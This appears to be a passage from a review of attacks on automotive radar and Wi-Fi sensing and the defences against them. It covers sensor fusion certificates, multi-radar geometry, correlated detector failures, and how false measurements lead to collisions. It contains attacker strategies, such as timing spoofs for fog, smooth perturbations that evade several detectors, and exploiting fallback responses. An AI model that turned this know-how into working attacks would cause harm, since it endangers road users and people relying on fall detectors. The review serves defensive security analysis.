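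The tests against an adaptive attacker pursued an unusual goal. In one, Xu and colleagues moved image points by 15 pixels each to find out how many an attacker must change to make PhyScout's error rise. The answer was over 62 per cent of the points. In the other, they optimised small image patches for the same purpose, with little effect. (For the largest patch, the reported mean error is higher than the reported maximum, so one of those numbers must be wrong.)

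Both attacks try to cause a false alarm. An attacker who wants a phantom accepted must instead lower the error, and only for the points inside the phantom's box, which may be a handful rather than most of the image. Neither test measured how hard that would be.

### A guarantee for fused sensors

In *COMMIT*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) extended randomised smoothing from a single sensor to a camera and LiDAR together. They wanted to know whether a detector will still find the car in front if that car turns or its distance changes, since even such ordinary changes can mislead a neural network.

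The software adds noise to both inputs, runs the detector many times and takes the median confidence. It repeats this for closely spaced positions of the car. Let M_x be the largest change in the image between any covered position and the nearest one tested, and M_p the same for the LiDAR points. With noise levels σ_x and σ_p, the median at every covered position is at least as high as a lower percentile of the confidence at one of the tested positions:

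q = Φ(−√(M_x²/σ_x² + M_p²/σ_p²)),

where Φ(a) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a. If the two ratios are 0.3 and 0.4, the root is 0.5 and q is 31 per cent. The guaranteed confidence is therefore the lowest 31st percentile among the tested positions.

The calculation is slow, but a manufacturer can do it before selling the car. Huang and colleagues covered rotations of up to 30 degrees either way in steps of 0.1 degrees, with 1,000 noisy copies at each step, which took 600,000 runs per scene. The table shows the share of 62 simulated scenes in which the guarantee held at a required confidence of 0.8.

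| Model | Sensors | Car ahead turned by up to 30 degrees | Car ahead moved between 10 and 15 metres away |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | Camera | 75.8 per cent | 27.4 per cent |
| SECOND | LiDAR | 0 per cent | 0 per cent |
| CLOCs | Camera and LiDAR | 50.0 per cent | 61.3 per cent |
| FocalsConv | Camera and LiDAR | 100 per cent | 0 per cent |

Fusion helped in some cases and hurt in others. FocalsConv had the best result for rotation but no guarantee for changes in distance, where the camera alone did better. Only CLOCs could also guarantee a reasonably accurate box around the car over the full range of rotation and distance changes, and it did so in about half of the scenes.

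None of this covers a spoofed radar. The models have no radar input, and the guarantee concerns a real car that moves, which changes both sensors' data consistently. Adding radar would not be enough, because a full-strength phantom changes one input by a large amount. Under the formula, if one ratio rises to 3, q falls to about 0.1 per cent, and the guarantee is practically useless even if the other sensor is untouched. A certificate against spoofing would need a different assumption, such as that the attacker can change one sensor's data without limit but can't change the others'.

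### Several radios in different places

The second opinion can also come from another radio, as long as it is somewhere else. Suppose an attacker's reflector adds a distance δ to its echo. Each radar puts the phantom on its own line of sight through the device, δ metres behind it. If the lines of sight of two radars meet at an angle θ, the phantoms are

2δ sin(θ/2)

metres apart. For two radars 1.6 metres apart on the same bumper and a device 20 metres ahead, θ is about 4.6 degrees. A phantom 10 metres behind the device then appears at two places only 0.8 metres apart. A bearing error of one degree at that distance is already half a metre, so the car might not notice. If one of the radars stands at the roadside and the lines of sight meet at 60 degrees, the two phantoms are 10 metres apart.

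To make both radars locate the phantom at the same point, a single device would have to lie on both lines of sight to the phantom, and those lines meet only at that point. The attacker therefore needs several devices, or a transmitter that can forge the direction its signals arrive from and send each radar a different signal that the other doesn't receive.

Indoor sensors may measure only the length of the path from transmitter to person to receiver. If position is treated as two-dimensional, two path lengths usually can't expose a false measurement, because some position will fit both. A third can. For example, suppose a room of 6 by 5 metres has a transmitter in one corner and receivers in the other three. An attacker's device, one metre from each of the two walls that meet at the transmitter's corner, repeats the signal with a delay that adds 3 metres to each measured path. The receivers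 in the two neighbouring corners measure paths of 9.5 and 8.5 metres, which fit a person near the middle of the room. The receiver in the opposite corner measures 10.8 metres, but it would measure 7.9 metres if a person were there.

Wi-Fi can detect a gap of 2.9 metres, since a 160 MHz channel can separate paths that differ in length by about 1.9 metres. Receivers with narrower channels might miss it. The system also has to know where the receivers are, and either synchronise them or measure each delay relative to the direct signal.

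The geometric argument for this defence is much stronger than the measured evidence. The closest test is a set of metasurface experiments by Kortz and colleagues. Their deepfakes became less accurate when the victim measured many antenna links over a wide band, but the team only proposed a check for agreement between links. Hiding an object may also be easier than faking one, because the attacker doesn't need to make several receivers agree on a position. The *mmVanish* attack can already hide objects from more than one radar.

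Cars could compare their measurements with those of other cars. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (Medam, 2026) proposes that each vehicle check incoming warnings against its own radar, LiDAR and camera within 10 milliseconds. Doubtful cases would go to a roadside computer, which would compare reports from several vehicles within another 50 milliseconds. The paper describes an architecture and contains no simulation or test.

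Medam also points out that in any system that counts witnesses, a single attacker can pose as dozens of vehicles and outvote the honest ones. Digital signatures only partly help, because a compromised car with valid credentials can sign a false report. The receivers therefore need identities that are hard to multiply and positions that are known independently of their reports.

### Fog, darkness and blocked views

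Cameras are least reliable in the conditions that cars carry radar to handle. Zhou and colleagues list darkness, glare, rain and fog among the conditions that radar tolerates well. If fog raises the camera's distance error from 2 metres to 5, the three-sigma limit grows from 6 metres to 15. The system can accept the larger limit or suspend the check, but either way an attacker can wait for bad weather. PhyScout's threat model excludes heavy fog and very dim light. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that relying on the camera creates a single point of failure.

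A missing camera detection is weaker evidence of a phantom when the camera often misses real cars. Suppose that in clear weather the camera misses 5 per cent of real cars at a given distance and almost never reports a car where the radar has only a phantom. A missing camera detection then multiplies the odds that the radar has detected a phantom rather than a real car by about 20. If the camera misses 70 per cent of real cars in fog, the factor is only 1.4.

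The camera also can't expose a phantom in a place it can't see, such as behind a lorry, around a bend or outside the edge of the image. A useful checker therefore needs to report when it could not check a detection, as well as when the sensors agree or disagree. How often it can't check in ordinary driving matters as much as the detection rate in good conditions, because an attacker can choose where to put the phantom.

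### Cameras and wearables at home

The same method applies to Wi-Fi sensing in a home, although none of these vehicle tests covers it. A wristband with a motion sensor should record a jolt at about the time the Wi-Fi system reports a fall. A simple infrared motion detector should respond when someone walks through the room, so a lack of response would help expose a metasurface that imitates a person in an empty room. The residual here is often a timing difference or a missing event rather than a distance. If the Wi-Fi model uses two-second windows, the timing check can't be much more precise than that.

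Each of these sensors misses some events. A wristband can't record a fall while it is off the wrist and charging, and an intruder won't be wearing one. An infrared detector can't detect a person through a wall as Wi-Fi sensing can, so a disagreement between the two may only mean that the person is in the next room.

A camera would give the clearest evidence, but many people choose radio sensing for bedrooms and bathrooms because they don't want a camera there. If the device processed the images itself and passed on only a yes or no, people would lose less privacy, but malware could still take over the camera.

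A camera that switches on only after a radio alarm can expose a false fall, but it can't catch an event the radio misses. If the attacker hides a real fall or a burglar from the Wi-Fi sensor, no alarm occurs and the camera stays off. An attacker who can cause false alarms could also use them to turn the camera on at will. For a bathroom, a pressure mat or an infrared detector that runs all the time may be the better check, even though it supplies much less evidence than a picture.

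## Do the defences work better together, and what does an alarm achieve?

A second detector helps only if it catches attacks that the first one misses. Suppose two detectors, whose errors are independent, each miss 10 per cent of attacks and raise a false alarm on 1 per cent of clean inputs. A system that raises the alarm when either detector fires misses 0.1 × 0.1 of attacks, or 1 per cent, and its false-alarm rate is 1 − 0.99², or about 2 per cent. If both detectors must agree, the system misses 1 − 0.9² of attacks, or 19 per cent, while false alarms fall to 0.01 per cent. For a sensor that makes one decision a second, the 864 false alarms a day from a single detector would become about 1,700 under the first rule and about nine under the second.

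Independence is a strong assumption. If each detector misses a share m of attacks, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

P(both miss) = m² + ρm(1 − m).

The same formula gives the chance that both raise a false alarm. The table shows what happens to the pair as the correlation grows.

| Correlation | Missed if either can raise the alarm | False alarms if either can | Missed if both must agree | False alarms if both must |
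|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 per cent | 2 per cent | 19 per cent | 0.01 per cent |
| 0.5 | 5.5 per cent | 1.5 per cent | 14.5 per cent | 0.5 per cent |
| 1 | 10 per cent | 1 per cent | 10 per cent | 1 per cent |

### One manipulation, two failures

The measured correlation between detectors' misses depends on which attacks are in the test. Suppose nine in ten test perturbations are rough and the rest are smooth, and two detectors both catch all the rough ones and miss all the smooth ones. Each detector misses 10 per cent of the perturbations, and so does the pair. An attacker who knows this will send only smooth perturbations, and the pair will miss them all.

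A smooth perturbation could defeat several Wi-Fi sensing defences at once. It passes a low-pass filter, may leave little for NoiFi's autoencoder to extract, and can stay within the delays that a real room produces. In the extreme case, a perfect physical deepfake defeats any number of detectors that examine only the channel measurement. Kortz and colleagues similarly object that anomaly detection in general makes attacks harder but assumes that an attack leaves an anomaly.

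A second neural network that reads the same CSI will probably add less protection than an infrared motion detector, because an attacker would have to fool the detector by other means.

The same reasoning applies when one layer blocks attacks and another detects them. An attack succeeds with probability

P(passes the first layer) × P(passes the second, given that it passed the first).

A random waveform and a detector used together will probably stop fewer forgeries than their separate test results suggest. Suppose the waveform stops 80 per cent of forgeries and the detector misses 10 per cent in its own tests. If the detector also missed 10 per cent of the forgeries that got past the waveform, 2 per cent of all forgeries would succeed. But the ones that get past the waveform come from attackers who managed to follow it, so they probably look more like real echoes than the forgeries in the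 detector's tests did. If the detector misses half of them, 10 per cent of all forgeries succeed.

### Tests of several layers together

A limited literature search found no experiment that protected one radio sensing system at two or more layers and measured the defences both separately and together. One may exist, but the closest studies do not settle whether the defences work better together.

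Sun and colleagues separately tested two defences for the same car radar, randomised chirps and the detector that caught 98.9 per cent of forged signals. The two could complement each other, because a phantom smeared by random phases still changes the received signal, and the detector checks for changes in the signal's statistics. But both might miss a passive reflector, because it returns the correct random chirp and its echo may have the same statistics as an ordinary object's.

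Akgul and colleagues combined two layers in their sensing system, a cryptographic proof and a model that abstains when it is unsure. Only the abstentions gave any protection against replayed radio signals. The researchers didn't test an attacker who tried to keep the model confident. SAFELOC also has two layers, but it locates phones rather than sensing people.

A proper test would compare the undefended system with each defence alone and with both together, using a new adaptive attack for each version. Testers would also have to measure the false-alarm rate again, because a random waveform may change the background that a detector learned as normal.

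### From a false measurement to a collision

An attack that gets past every detector may still have no effect on the vehicle. In *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) examined 121 papers on cars, ground robots and drones to find out how a false measurement leads to physical harm. For each attack, two experts independently drew a graph from the manipulated sensor through the software to the physical consequence, then resolved their differences. They rated each error by how precisely the attacker controls it, how steady it is from frame to frame, how large it is and how close to the vehicle it appears.

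In a typical self-driving car, tracking software joins detections from successive frames into a path for each object. Prediction software extends that path into the future, and planning software decides whether to brake, steer or continue. Each stage can weaken or strengthen an error.

Tracking usually filters out a phantom that appears in a single frame. But once the tracker has accepted an object, it fills in missing detections, so an attack that works in only some frames can still produce a steady false track. Prediction can then make a distant phantom dangerous. In an example with LiDAR, placing a false object within 5 metres of the car is difficult, but a phantom farther away can appear to move into the car's path. The planner brakes hard for this distant phantom because the predicted collision is close.

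The table shows what the graphs imply for radar.

| Attack on the radar | Possible effect on the car | Main preconditions |
|---|---|---|
| Forged signals create a phantom | It stays put, brakes or changes lane | The phantom is close and lasts for several frames, and the car relies on radar alone |
| Strong signals hide a real object | It hits the object | The object stays hidden in every frame, and the car relies on radar alone |
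| Reflective tags falsify distance, angle or speed | It brakes or hits something | The error persists, radar dominates the fusion, and the traffic situation is suitable |

The condition about other sensors is the least tested. The review covers 59 attacks on object detection or localisation, and researchers had tested only four of them against sensor fusion.

In Sun and colleagues' driving experiments with Apollo, the effect of a phantom depended on the situation. In one scenario, the car was travelling at 50 kilometres per hour and braked hard for a phantom 27 metres ahead. When the car was waiting at a traffic light, a phantom more than 15 metres away did not block it if the next lane was free. Apollo drove around the phantom, so the attacker would have had to block both lanes.

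Ending an attack can be as dangerous as starting one. In another scenario, the car slowed behind a phantom vehicle and sped up when the phantom vanished. The attackers then made a parked truck appear 6 degrees, or about 4 metres, to the side of its true position, so the lane looked clear and the car would have hit the truck.

An attack's effect also depends on the driving software. According to Zhang, Luo and colleagues, Apollo uses a neural network to predict movement only when an object is close and the road has no clear lane markings. Otherwise it relies mainly on the lanes, and it may make no prediction for an object that moves too slowly. An attack that fools the network in isolation might therefore have no effect on the planner.

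An attacker needs less precision to cause other errors than to hide a car. In a software test on nuScenes recordings, Zhang, Luo and colleagues switched a nearby car's label between "car" and "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker discarded the car's history and started a new track, which was too short for the prediction software to use. Delaying the LiDAR data by one second made a fusion model miss a vehicle 10 metres ahead. Neither test involved radar or a physical attack.

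The graphs can show that an attack lacks a necessary step, but they don't give the probability of a crash. Fifteen specialists each checked a graph for a paper they had written or knew well. At least 90 per cent rated their graph correct or largely correct on each of six points, but only 53 per cent approved of how it represented uncertainty.

### What the system does after an alarm

An alarm can stop a false measurement from reaching the planner, but the system then needs a fallback response. An attacker who knows that response can trigger it on purpose. The table gives plausible ways to exploit five such responses.

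| Response | Exploiting it in a car | Exploiting it in a fall detector |
|---|---|---|
| Discard the measurement | Disturb a real car's echo so that the radar drops it | Cause interference during a real fall |
| Lower its weight | Make the radar look unreliable, then deceive the camera | Keep the radio evidence too weak to report a fall |
| Fall back on another sensor | Wait for fog or blind the camera | Wait until the wristband is charging |
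| Stop | Block a junction or cause a rear-end collision | Leave the person unmonitored |
| Call a person | Raise the alarm when there is no time to react | Send carers out so often that they stop responding |

*Detecting and Mitigating Spoofing Attack Against an Automotive Radar* (Kapoor, Vora and Kang, 2018) describes a radar that picks a narrow beam at random for each transmission and discards as suspicious any reflection it can't pair with a transmitted beam. This keeps out some forged signals, but it is safe only if the radar still recognises real echoes while an attacker is transmitting. The scheme has been tested only in simulation.

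Discarding a possible obstacle also conflicts with the common safety principle of acting when any one sensor reports danger. For this reason, Ordean and Garcia doubt in *Millimeter-Wave Automotive Radar Spoofing* that comparing sensors would stop phantoms in practice. A car that follows the principle brakes for a radar phantom even when the camera shows an empty road. Not every design follows it. For example, the detection models that Zhou and colleagues tested typically drop radar points that match nothing in the image.

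Stopping at every alarm can make an attack easier. If a car has no detector, an attacker who wants it to stop has to forge a phantom at a suitable distance and keep it there. If the car stops whenever its detector finds something suspicious, crude noise may be enough to stop it, even though the detector correctly recognises the attack.

A driver may not be able to take over in time. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car reaches an obstacle 27 metres away in 1.94 seconds, less than the average driver's reaction time of 2.3 seconds that Sun and colleagues cite. Medam rules out human decisions for warnings between vehicles, which arrive every 100 milliseconds. His proposed system can accept, drop or quarantine a warning, or send it to a roadside computer. It tends to send doubtful warnings to the roadside computer, because dropping a genuine emergency warning could cause the accident that the warning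 was meant to prevent. However, an attacker might overload that computer with doubtful warnings.

A milder response than full braking can leave time to check whether an obstacle is real. Suppose a car at 50 kilometres per hour detects a suspicious stationary obstacle 27 metres ahead and can brake at 8 metres per second squared on a dry road. If it checks for one second without slowing, it can still stop with about a metre to spare. If it brakes gently at 2 metres per second squared during that second, it has about 5 metres to spare. On a wet road, where it might manage only 5 metres per second squared, braking gently during the check would still leave no margin. An attacker can still slow the car with a phantom obstacle, but gentle braking is less likely than full braking to cause a rear-end collision.

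A fall detector usually has more time, so it could phone the resident before calling for help. But someone who is unconscious can't answer, so silence must not cancel the alarm. This means an attacker who fakes a fall while the resident is out could still cause a carer to be sent to an empty home. If this happens often, the family may switch the detector off, and a real fall will then go unnoticed.

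It would help to have separate alarms for "someone may have fallen" and "the sensor may be under attack". Evidence of interference is a reason to inspect the sensor and check on the resident by other means, but it doesn't show that nobody has fallen. With separate alarms, an attacker could still waste people's time, but interference alone would no longer suppress a call for help.

### What the automotive rules require

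UN Regulation 155 makes cybersecurity part of the approval of new vehicle types in countries that apply it. The manufacturer must have an approved cybersecurity management system, assess the risks to the vehicle, take proportionate measures against them, and be able to detect and respond to attacks. The regulation's list of threats includes interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors, so a manufacturer can't leave sensors out of its assessment.

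ISO/SAE 21434 is an engineering standard for doing this work over a vehicle's life. Engineers identify what needs protecting, estimate the possible harm and the feasibility of each attack, and decide how to treat the risk. The feasibility estimate can include the time, skill and equipment an attacker needs. Engineers need to revise those estimates for radar spoofing as attacks like MadRadar remove the need to know the victim's settings in advance.

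Neither document prescribes a radar waveform, a minimum detection rate for forged echoes or a maximum false-alarm rate. Both let the manufacturer decide whether a car should brake, ignore the object or hand over to the driver after a spoofing alarm, so two approved cars could respond to the same forged echo in opposite ways. Medam lists the lack of a regulatory framework for automatic security responses as an open problem.
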